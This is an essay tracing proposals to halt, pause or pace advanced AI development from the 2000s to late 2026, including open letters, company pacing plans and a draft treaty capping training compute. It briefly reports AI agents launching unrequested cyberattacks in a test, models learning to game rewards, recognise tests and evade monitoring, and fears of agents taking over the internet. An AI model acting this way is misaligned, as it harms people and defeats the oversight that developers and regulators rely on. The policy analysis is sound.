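In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom looked for a way to influence technology without banning it, because he thought it was probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential. A ban that is sometimes broken may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, since a few violations do little damage, but a single release of self-copying nanomachines could wipe out humanity.

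Bostrom thought people had more influence over how quickly technologies arrive, and perhaps over their order, than over whether they arrive at all. He proposed speeding up protective technologies and delaying dangerous ones, which he called differential technological development. In biology, this would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

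He put superintelligence on the list of technologies to speed up, so the principle that people now offer as an alternative to halting AI was originally a reason to develop it faster. He believed humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point regardless, and that a superintelligence could help with the other risks. If it arrived before nanotechnology, it could shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive nanomachines and the defences against them. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer if it came first.

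This conclusion depends on how the danger from AI compares with the others, and on whether extra time would make AI safer. The view lasted until at least 2015, when Nick Beckstead wrote that speeding up advanced AI could easily reduce the total risk of the most extreme catastrophes. Grace quotes him, but by 2022 she had not heard the argument for some time.

Other researchers applied Bostrom's principle within AI and wanted safety work to outpace capability work. Sotala and Yampolskiy pointed out that it is hard to know what to speed up. Better computer networks, for example, might help a dangerous AI spread, or they might be harder to attack. Some people wanted to invest in AGI early, while the hardware was still primitive enough to keep progress slow and gradual.

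### Regulation and arms control

James Hughes, a sociologist, argued in 2001 for regulating dangerous technologies instead of relinquishing them. In Sotala and Yampolskiy's summary, he thought outlawing a technology would only move it to other countries. He also rejected Joy's best precedent, biological weapons. Countries had given up the weapons, but none had given up peaceful biotechnology such as vaccine research, and nobody should want them to. With AGI, no clear line would separate safe research from dangerous research. He wanted governments to handle AI as they had handled earlier technologies, through national agencies and international cooperation.

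Hughes's objection that no clear line separates safe research from dangerous research also applies to his own proposal. Without such a line, a regulator would not know what to forbid either. But a regulator can adjust its rules as it learns, which is harder with a worldwide prohibition.

Carl Shulman, who worked with the Singularity Institute, examined the race objection more carefully. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009), he noted that some people wanted regulation to slow AI down, while others replied that competing countries would defeat it, sometimes citing failures to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. He asked how AI differed from the nuclear case. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) concluded that states would have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder.

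The gains would be larger because of a possible "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design better AI systems and progress speeds up enormously. A country only months behind could find itself many generations of technology behind, and the leader might be able to disarm it safely, even of nuclear weapons. Longer gaps have occurred before, as the first five nuclear powers first tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. Developing AI could also cause an accidental catastrophe. All of humanity would bear that risk, but the benefits of being first would go mainly to the winner, so each competitor would have a reason to take more risk than was good for everyone.

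AI research would be harder to control than nuclear work because, as Drexler had already argued, it is easier to hide. Inspectors would have to monitor scientists and computers throughout every participating country. Sanctions might not work, since a country that secretly set off an intelligence explosion could become strong enough to ignore them.

Shulman and Armstrong thought that an outright ban would require strong evidence of very high risks in the near term. They were more hopeful about an agreement to avoid a race, develop AI under stricter safety measures and share the benefits. Early AI systems might help to enforce it. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, Shulman suggested machine inspectors that could report treaty violations and nothing else, so a state could give them access to its secrets. Shulman later contributed to *Racing to the Precipice*, a mathematical model of teams competing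 to build the first AI. According to MIRI's summary, more teams and more hostility between them can increase the danger.

### What the 2013 survey concluded

By 2013 there were enough proposals to fill a long survey. Sotala and Yampolskiy sorted them into three groups. Societal proposals concern what people and governments should do. External constraints limit what an AGI can do, for instance by confining it to an isolated computer, and internal constraints are ways of designing it to have safe goals. The survey divided the societal proposals into five classes:

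| Class | Examples | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | AGI is too distant to matter, or the risk is small | Requires more confidence than anyone can justify |
| Integrate AGI into society | Property law, taxes, encouraging good values | Works only if people can already build safe AGI |
| Regulate research | Review boards, treaties, funding for safety work, surveillance | Generally supportive, though unsure which approach is best |
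| Enhance human abilities | Copying human minds into computers | Might buy time |
| Relinquish the technology | Outlawing AGI, restricting hardware | Not viable |

In their survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy cited Weng and colleagues, who had considered outlawing AGI either permanently or until society could settle conflicts between human and robot values. They also discussed McKibben's historical examples of societies giving up technologies: China gave up seafaring in the 1400s, Japan gave up firearms in the 1600s, and Western countries more recently abandoned the pesticide DDT, the refrigerant gases called CFCs, and genetically modified crops. Sotala and Yampolskiy answered that China now has a navy, Japan fought in the Second World War, and American farmers widely grow modified crops. They added that AGI, unlike DDT and CFCs, probably has no reasonable substitute.

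They found no case in which people had permanently given up a general-purpose technology like AGI, and they saw no theoretical reason to expect relinquishment to work in the future. They therefore did not consider it "a viable class of proposals".

That verdict applies only to relinquishing AGI "for good". It doesn't cover a moratorium that ends when a set condition is met, and the survey classed several such proposals as regulation. Grant Wilson had suggested a treaty under which states would regulate dangerous research, or temporarily prohibit it, once a body of experts agreed there was reasonable concern. Yampolskiy had helped to propose review boards that could impose partial or complete bans on AGI research. The survey therefore left more room for a halt than its rejection of relinquishment suggests.

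The survey supported regulation only mildly. A single uncooperative country could cause a catastrophe, and limits in one country might encourage others to hurry. Researchers who thought the fears were exaggerated might follow only the letter of the rules. On the other hand, countries had successfully regulated many technologies together, and an AGI arms race seemed one of the worst possible outcomes. The survey also said that advanced research usually needs major investments, which governments might detect without watching everybody. Its main recommendation, however, was to fund more research on safe AGI.

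### Grace's diagnosis

By 2022 Yudkowsky had lost hope that the field would make AI safe in time, but he still did not expect restraint to save anyone. In passages that Grace quotes, he wrote that if the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's researchers would destroy the world perhaps a year later. He argued that restraint by the most powerful developers would only buy time unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide.

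Grace thought this reasoning was a mistake. In her December 2022 essay, she told the field's history as a comic dialogue. One group plans to design a godlike, perfectly good AI, works on it for a decade and a half, and gives up. Others ask whether they should try to stop people from building dangerous AI. The first group replies that this would require coordinating many people, which they would have to be delusional to attempt.

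She began with the reasons people gave openly. The blogger Scott Alexander had published a set of them earlier that year, which she summarised as follows:

- Slowing down could lose an arms race. Campaigns would mostly affect the United States and the most careful companies, so less careful developers would get there first.
- Avoiding the race would require coordination with the whole world, including large and frightening countries that are hard to talk to.
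- Campaigning against AI progress would betray the developers, many of whom were friends of the safety researchers. Their goodwill also helped to ensure that companies took safety seriously.

Grace disputed that going faster would help even in a race. She was more indignant about the third reason, arguing that developers have no moral right to endanger the world, so asking them to be careful cannot be a betrayal. Many of them also thought the risk was serious. In surveys she cited, the median machine-learning researcher gave AI a 5 to 10% chance of causing human extinction. If safety researchers feared that developers would punish them for speaking up, she wrote, they should say that was their reason. And if a campaign would ruin their friendships, someone outside the field could run it.

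The point about outsiders is good but does not fully answer Alexander, because developers might not distinguish the safety researchers they knew from a public campaign that used the same arguments. Researchers who depended more on access to companies had more to lose.

Grace had also heard the objection that a campaign would gain only a few years. She answered that even one extra year would give researchers time to work and might let politics or public opinion change. Others feared that regulators would not understand AI. She thought they wouldn't need to, since ignorant rules slow things down all the time. Such rules can slow AI in general, but they could also slow safety research or miss the most dangerous projects. Others argued that fast progress now might be smoother and therefore safer, and she said it could go either way.

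She also suspected motives that people were less likely to admit. Those who expected AI to bring very long and happy lives might die before it arrived if it was delayed. People who loved technology found it painful to side with the Luddites, and working out how to create a mind was too fascinating to give up easily. Opposing somebody else's work felt hostile. People associated a slowdown with sabotage, so they dropped the idea before considering duller options, such as lobbying companies to agree on when to pause. They tended to see restraint as radical, although Grace could list many valuable technologies that people had slowed for safety or ethical reasons.

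She also described a habit of treating any imperfect obstacle as worthless. People assume that a delay will last no time at all if it cannot last forever, and that a rule is useless if it will not stop every project. Merkle had reasoned this way in 2000, when he said that relinquishment fails unless everyone complies.

Her main complaint was that researchers met enormous technical difficulties with enthusiasm but took the difficulties of slowing AI down as a reason to stop thinking about it. The 2013 survey supports her. In it, Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote that formally proving an AGI would keep its good goals might be impossible, but recommended trying anyway because nothing else could give high confidence in its safety. They didn't recommend the same persistence with relinquishment.

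Part of the difference is defensible. A small group can start technical research without anyone's permission, and if it fails it may do little harm, whereas a failed campaign could make enemies or drive research into secrecy. But building a safe AI first also requires other developers to cooperate, or at least to be slower. Sotala and Yampolskiy themselves pointed out that one safe AI does not stop somebody else from building a dangerous one. Its builders would have to finish far enough ahead to protect everyone else, or persuade other developers to use their methods. This coordination problem was easy to overlook while the technical problem remained unsolved.

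### Restraint under other names

Miles Brundage, who then worked on AI policy at OpenAI, commented that Grace had grouped together very different activities, such as moving people from capability work to safety work, limiting access to computing power, restraining the release of products and agreeing on best practices. He said many of these were already happening. He would have reserved the term "slowing down AI" for reducing the rate at which AI capabilities improve. He also thought many of her arguments answered misconceptions about AI policy in general.

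Another commenter asked whether restraint in releasing products would reduce companies' funding and so slow progress. Brundage thought the connection between product releases and progress was weak at the time. Computing had become cheaper for reasons that had little to do with the most powerful AI systems, such as demand from video games, and investors supported some laboratories as long-term bets. He accepted that this might be changing. He also thought that safety suffered more from a shortage of good ideas and people to carry them out than from companies choosing speed over caution.

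Even so, Brundage agreed that there was relatively little work on slowing AI in his narrower sense. Grace had already acknowledged that people were thinking seriously about differential progress and about coordinating a slowdown later. They disagreed mostly about what to call this work, and neither found much direct effort to slow AI development at that time.

Grace had little evidence about the wider field. She wrote that she had only "a one-person window" into a large community, and that conversations in Washington, or elsewhere in Berkeley, might be different. She did not survey other researchers, and she said several times that her guesses about their motives might be unfair. Her claim that people dismissed the idea has more support than her explanation of why, because Yudkowsky, Alexander and the 2010 institute paper all gave their reasons in writing. Hibbard, Wilson and Shulman show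 that not everyone dismissed it.

Grace gave little attention to a simpler explanation for the early years, which is that nobody knew how to build AGI, so there was no particular project to stop. Shulman and Armstrong had observed that it would be very hard to persuade governments to give up the benefits of AI over a distant, unpredictable danger, and in 2013 most academics did not consider AGI a serious threat. This was a reasonable excuse for not campaigning in 2005, but a much weaker one by the end of 2022, when companies were openly trying to build AGI and many of their own researchers thought it might kill everyone.

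## How did the idea return after 2022, and how far has it got?

### The open letter of March 2023

In March 2023, three months after Grace's essay, a nonprofit called the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter calling on every AI laboratory to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The institute wanted the pause to be public, verifiable by outsiders and joined by all the key developers. If the companies could not arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols strict enough to make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

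To support its call for a pause, the institute cited a document OpenAI had published a month earlier. *Planning for AGI and beyond* suggested that leading developers might at some point need to limit how fast they increased the computing power behind new models. The institute agreed, and wrote that this point was now. OpenAI had also written that stopping AGI for ever was neither possible nor desirable, but the institute was not asking for that. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the institute did not want to end AI research in general or withdraw products already on the market.

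The letter gave much less detail about how the pause would work. It included no method for checking that a company had stopped training, and no rule for what would happen if the protocols weren't ready after six months.

The signatories included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Elon Musk. The institute's page lists 31,810 signatures, although one count from 2023 put the total above 50,000 within two months. The institute may have removed some, since false names appeared on the list early on.

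No pause followed, and no government imposed a moratorium. In April, Altman said that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he also criticised the letter and did not commit to a pause. In May, Google announced that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4. In July, Musk launched his own AI company, xAI.

### What the signatories wanted

For *Why They're Worried*, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), asked early signatories why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred people on the list whose addresses were public and nearly all the early signatories connected to MIT, 143 people in total. They received 37 contributions, some through short online forms, and interviewed 21 signatories.

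Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, said he did not believe that anybody who signed expected one. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed despite disagreeing with almost every line of the letter, and one anonymous signatory had not read all of it. Most of this group did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. They worried about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs, people becoming attached to chatbots, and the power of a few large companies.

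They signed anyway because they wanted somebody's attention. Some hoped to give cautious developers an excuse to slow down. Others, such as the robot ethicist Alan Winfield, were addressing regulators. He said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. James Koppel, who was mainly worried about extinction, was willing to do a lot to persuade one more person to take the risk seriously.

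They disagreed just as much about what should happen next. Koppel thought nobody should build systems more powerful than GPT-4 if there was even a 1% chance that they would wipe out humanity. Perilli wanted OpenAI to let others examine its data and training methods, but didn't want it to stop what it was doing. Andrew Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by reward), wanted strong regulation of industry but not of research.

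The sample is small and skewed towards MIT, and only about a quarter of the people contacted contributed. It also excludes experts who refused to sign. So it can't show what share of the signatories held each view, but it shows that signing was poor evidence that someone expected a pause, or even wanted the one proposed.

### Yudkowsky's shutdown and PauseAI

Yudkowsky did not sign, because he thought the letter asked for too little. A week later, he wrote in *Time* that if anyone built a superhuman AI under anything like current conditions, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die. He called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. States would shut down the large clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model. They would lower the cap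 as algorithms improved, which addresses the main weakness of a fixed cap.

He also wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and should fear a war less than a violation of the moratorium. This attracted most of the attention. The proposal was extreme, but anyone who proposes a worldwide ban has to say what happens when a country ignores it, and the Future of Life Institute had not done so.

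His view that partial restraint would only buy time had not changed since 2022, but he now publicly asked for progress to stop everywhere.

In May 2023 the software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in the Netherlands. It campaigns for a treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers know how to make them safe and keep them under democratic control. The group began with a small protest outside Microsoft's Brussels office, and later held protests in several countries around the international AI summits. PauseAI has not obtained its treaty, but the proposal no longer depends on one author's continued interest, as it did in Joy's time.

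### A speed limit, and then a condition

The same month, OpenAI's leaders proposed an alternative to a halt in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They suggested that developers could agree to limit the yearly growth of the most advanced AI capabilities. They also proposed an international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, to oversee every project above some threshold of capability or computing power. The idea of limiting the rate of progress, later called pacing, therefore appeared soon after the 2023 pause letter.

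The team behind ChatGPT rejected stopping superintelligence altogether. They argued that the benefits were too large, and that each year it cost less to build and more people were trying. According to Antena 3's *Echipa din spatele ChatGPT face apel la reglementare*, they wrote that stopping it would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. But the agency they proposed would also have had to find and inspect every large AI project in the world. A permanent ban would eventually require more surveillance than that, because training would become cheap enough for small groups. A halt of a few years would not obviously require more surveillance than a limit on the speed of development.

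The Future of Life Institute tried again in October 2025 with its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition until there was scientific consensus and public support. This time it specified no model or number of months. Early supporters included the AI researchers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the Trump ally Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The institute now lists 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as for the 2023 letter.

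The public support clause gives ordinary people a veto even if the scientists are satisfied. The statement is therefore as much about consent as about safety, which probably helps explain why such different people signed it. It is also vaguer than the 2023 letter, because it doesn't specify who would measure the consensus or enforce the prohibition. The companies carried on. A bill in Congress later proposed banning superintelligence, but it has not become law.

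In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined in. Anthropic took a similar position in June. According to Shivam's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, the company said the world should have the option of temporarily slowing frontier development if AI began to speed up its own progress significantly. Supporting that option is a much weaker position than calling for a global pause.

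*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on the blog Tech Trenches, described Anthropic's pledge in June to pause as one that "never has to be kept", because it applied only if every rival paused too and one of them never would. It is fair to say that such a promise requires little of the company. It still has some value to a negotiator, because a company that would pause if others did is objecting to its rivals' behaviour, not to the pause itself.

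### The companies' own scientists

The employee statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) followed in July. Its signatories asked only for the tools to slow down later. They warned that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone.

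Most of the people Struckman and Kupiec had interviewed were academics. The new signatories worked for the companies that would have to slow down, and some ran the research. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI (Jakub Pachocki), Anthropic (Jared Kaplan) and Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement.

The letter's wording helped. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, praised the organisers for choosing "pacing" over older terms such as "pause" or "shutdown", and for separating preparation from an actual slowdown. He would have been more explicit about extinction. Some reporters missed the distinction between preparation and a slowdown. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a news agency story carried by ABC13 Houston, said the staff had urged the government to slow AI development.

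The signatories' personal comments varied almost as much as the interviews of 2023. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in a "deadly race" and had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes two much less enthusiastic supporters. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive.

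### September 2026

In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning publicly that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly. The newsletter writer Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, credits the resignation with making AI safety a mainstream concern. According to a Bloomberg report cited in Devor's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat*, Altman told OpenAI's employees that the company was open to slowing down but that he feared competitors would not want to coordinate.

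Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the next day, giving two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that, during a test, OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the whole internet.

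The first step in the Anthropic co-founder's plan, admitting evaluators, was the only one the company could take on its own. He was not willing to let China overtake the United States during a slowdown. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supported restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and better protecting AI models from theft.

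Altman agreed within days that the industry needed to pace frontier development, and said OpenAI would also let in independent evaluators. In a longer statement reported in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he insisted that pacing did not mean stopping, but accepted that it meant going more slowly than OpenAI otherwise could. OpenAI had begun to write "safety cases", explicit arguments that a training run would be safe, before large rounds of reinforcement learning. Altman thought companies could start such measures without waiting for a new law or an antitrust exemption. Measures that each company takes by itself probably avoid the antitrust problem that Felstead describes, but an agreement on how fast to develop AI may not.

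Hassabis and Musk also backed Amodei, though Musk qualified his support. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk said research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's main worry, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

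Anthropic followed the essay with some figures about itself. According to Globes' *אנתרופיק מציגה*, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most popular internal platform. None of Anthropic's models could yet do any of the research tasks the company examined without human involvement. In one week of July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety. That share gives some idea of how much room a company has to change its priorities without any agreement.

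Altman took the argument to the United Nations Security Council later that month. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reports that he said developers should not train AI systems unless they could make a strong case that the systems would remain under human control. Read literally, this is a conditional halt, because all training would have to stop whenever nobody could make that case. But he did not propose giving anyone other than the developer the power to reject a developer's case.

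OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to concentrate on safety, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, and said this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The halt was temporary, and no other company had to follow. President Trump and the Chinese state press both rejected a slowdown, and the leading companies continued to release more advanced models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which came out ten days after Amodei's essay.

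### Stopping against pacing

Devor reported that Amodei was open to a full pause enforced by governments. If he was, he later changed his mind. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are very large, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. In 2023, OpenAI had used almost the same words about a permanent stop.

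The benefits matter to him personally. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he knows that people can die because of a delay. A permanent ban would give up such cures unless narrower AI systems could find them. A pause would postpone them, and pacing would postpone them by less. The benefits alone are therefore not enough to show that pacing is right and pausing is wrong.

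Amodei's argument depends more on his belief that people can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. His rule lets developers continue until they themselves conclude that superintelligence isn't safe, whereas under the 2025 statement they would have to wait until scientists agreed that it was. If the evidence is unclear, as it probably will be, developers could carry on under Amodei's rule but not under the statement.

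Those who want a stop say that this leaves too much to chance. Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI, helped write a 2024 plan to prohibit superintelligence for 20 years. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz makes a related criticism of Amodei's argument that a careful company at the front of the race encourages its rivals to copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic also encourages them to race towards superintelligence, and that even the best current safety practices are "woefully inadequate". He accepts that good safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but Amodei needs them to work on much more capable ones.

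Others object to who would set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and accepts the general idea that regulation can change a technology's direction. But Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf does not think the industry should police itself.

Amodei's sequel partly answered this objection. He proposed a law under which public agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and could block their training or deployment. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. In the meantime, Anthropic would wait 14 days, and it had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

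The Tech Trenches blogger objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original schedule, that the company would decide for itself when it was ready, and that its new products had arrived on time. During the 14 days, Anthropic could still use the new model for safety work, and it would decide what counted as safety work. The complaint that nobody could audit the delay is a little too strong, because evaluators with the same access as employees might be able to check the dates. The size of the delay is a bigger problem. In September, Amodei had hoped to gain an extra year or two, and six weeks at one company is a small part of that.

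Supporters of fast development make the opposite complaint. In October 2025 David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain regulations that would hurt smaller companies. Amodei has acknowledged such accusations and says Anthropic supported regulation despite them. Sacks and the Tech Trenches blogger both suspect Anthropic benefits from sounding worried. They may be right, but a warning can be true even if the company giving it profits, and not all of the many employees who signed in July worked for Anthropic.

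### Agreed limits and how to measure them

OpenAI proposed limits on the same day that Amodei's sequel appeared. Altman and Brockman argued that people could lose control even of an AI that shared their values perfectly, if its intelligence went too far beyond their understanding. The limits would therefore rise as safety techniques improved and as people became more capable. The first limit would depend on whether people could still supervise what the models were doing.

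The proposal built on an essay that Pachocki published on 22 November. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, he warned that AI could speed up its own development as early as 2027. He suggested basing the limits on perplexity and other measurements.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, averaged over a large amount of text. With natural logarithms, perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options, so a lower number is better.

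A shared number is attractive because companies could agree on it before building the next model. Unlike a compute threshold, it also measures something about the model itself. This difference matters more than it used to. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, so a threshold at that level would have missed them.

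Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the company's loss figures, which laboratories rarely share, and said he was eager to work on common measures. He agreed that AI must not improve itself without human oversight. But he thought loss had serious drawbacks as a limit, mainly because it does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

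OpenAI's older models are a good example of this. IT之家 reports the capability scores below, which come from the version of an index combining many tests that Anthropic uses internally.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have nearly the same loss, but o3 is far more capable than GPT-4o. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two.

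Kaplan also warned that companies could manipulate the figure, and that a limit on pretraining would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning. Badly designed rewards can then teach a model to chase a high score by any available means. Anthropic's recent models with more pretraining had scored better on its automated tests for misaligned behaviour. He was cautious about this result, because models have become better at recognising when someone is testing them.

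These are good reasons not to use loss alone, but Pachocki had not proposed that. He had already admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Kaplan's alternative also combines several measures. He would test finished models for their capabilities and their ability to evade monitoring, track how much AI speeds up research, and keep outside auditors at the companies. He would also have companies wait before using a new model to develop the next one.

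The two companies were therefore closer on measurement than the exchange might suggest. They differed more over who should decide. OpenAI proposed an agreement between laboratories, while Amodei wanted a law. Diario TI notes that Altman and Brockman did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. They also did not say where the first limit should be, so nobody could tell whether it would ever require a company to stop.

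## Is today's proposal the same as the one made in the 1990s?

Altman and Brockman did not say where their first limit should be, and such gaps were normal in the 1990s. De Garis and Vinge discussed a ban without describing what researchers would have to stop doing. In 2000, Joy called for relinquishment without listing the knowledge he wanted people to give up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) makes a demand de Garis would recognise, but it is far more exact. It would ban training an AI system with more than a set number of arithmetic operations, and would let anyone keep up to a set number of chips without supervision.

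### Limiting hardware

Drexler had warned in 1986 that inspectors would find software much harder to detect than a reactor. In his later essay *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren*, the computer scientist Anthony Berglas proposed restricting hardware by limiting the production of ever more powerful processors, which would deprive any AI of computing power. He considered this urgent because he thought existing computers were already almost powerful enough.

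By the time of Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, Berglas no longer believed that anyone could restrict hardware effectively or prevent AGI in some other way. If ordinary computers were almost powerful enough for AGI, his plan would have to limit them too, and everyone who wanted a faster computer for some other purpose would have a reason to oppose it.

The essayist Gwern Branwen was more hopeful about hardware in *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012). Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Branwen pointed out that this progress depends on a few factories, each costing billions of dollars. Governments could regulate them fairly easily, and nobody could build one in secret.

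Whether restricting computers would help depended on how much computing AGI would need, which nobody knew. In 2010 the Singularity Institute guessed that a new insight about software mattered more than faster hardware. The most capable AI systems now need thousands of expensive, specialised chips. A government can restrict those chips and leave laptops alone, which was not an option when Berglas made his proposal.

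Aguirre's 2025 plan would limit the computing used for AI. Developers would first have to measure and report their computing in a standard way, so that others could tell whether a company had exceeded a limit. He would then cap the computing used to train a system, to keep it from becoming too powerful, and the computing used to run it, to keep it from working too fast. He expects superintelligent systems to think hundreds of times faster than people and to work together in very large groups. A cap on training alone would not stop a company from running thousands of copies of a permitted model.

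### The draft agreement, step by step

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published its draft agreement in November 2025, a month after the Statement on Superintelligence. Scher and colleagues wanted to show what the statement's prohibition could look like in practice. The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its Executive Council, which could admit other powerful states. The draft's four main parts are limits on training, control of chips, restrictions on research, and enforcement.

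Under the proposed limits, anyone could train a model with fewer than 10^22 operations without asking permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers would need approval and monitoring, and above 10^24 training would be illegal. The upper limit is lower than what some existing models required. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using both, but nobody could train another model on that scale. The authors chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a system dangerous, and they think a limit that is too high would do far more harm than one that is too low.

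To enforce the limits, the coalition would need to know where the chips are. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity consumption, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers. New chips would be easier to track because so few companies make them. The coalition would then gather the chips in monitored facilities. At first, inspectors would have constant physical access, mainly to check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips could do some of this checking, which would allow more uses with fewer inspections.

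Outside the monitored facilities, nobody would be allowed to keep more computing power in one place than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs about 10^15 operations a second in a number format commonly used for training, and a developer might get half of that in practice. By a rough calculation, 16 would take about two weeks to reach 10^22 operations, where training runs would start to need approval, and about four years to reach 10^24, where they would become illegal. An unsupervised owner could therefore evade the approval requirement much more easily than the ban.

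### Why the draft also restricts research

That margin of four years would shrink as algorithms and training data improved. If each unit of computing achieved three times as much each year as the year before, it would achieve 27 times as much after three years. To keep the permitted systems as weak as they were at the start, the coalition would then have to divide its threshold by 27, from 10^24 to about 3.7 × 10^22. The number of chips allowed outside monitored facilities would have to fall at the same rate, or the owner of 16 H100s could reach the new threshold in under two months.

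| Years after the start | Threshold with the same effect as 10^24 | H100s that would take four years to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 0.6 |

By the third year, the coalition would have to supervise every H100. If it left the threshold at 10^24 instead, a legal training run could achieve as much as a run of 2.7 × 10^25 operations could at the start. That is within the range Aguirre gives for the leading models of early 2025.

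The parties could change the thresholds during the negotiations or afterwards. But lowering them quickly enough would be difficult, so Scher and colleagues also want to slow the improvement by forbidding some machine-learning research. The ban would include work that could make violations harder to detect, such as a method for training a large model across many small, scattered clusters. If the restrictions cut the yearly improvement from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.2, the threshold would have to fall only to about 5.8 × 10^23 after three years, and people could still keep nine chips.

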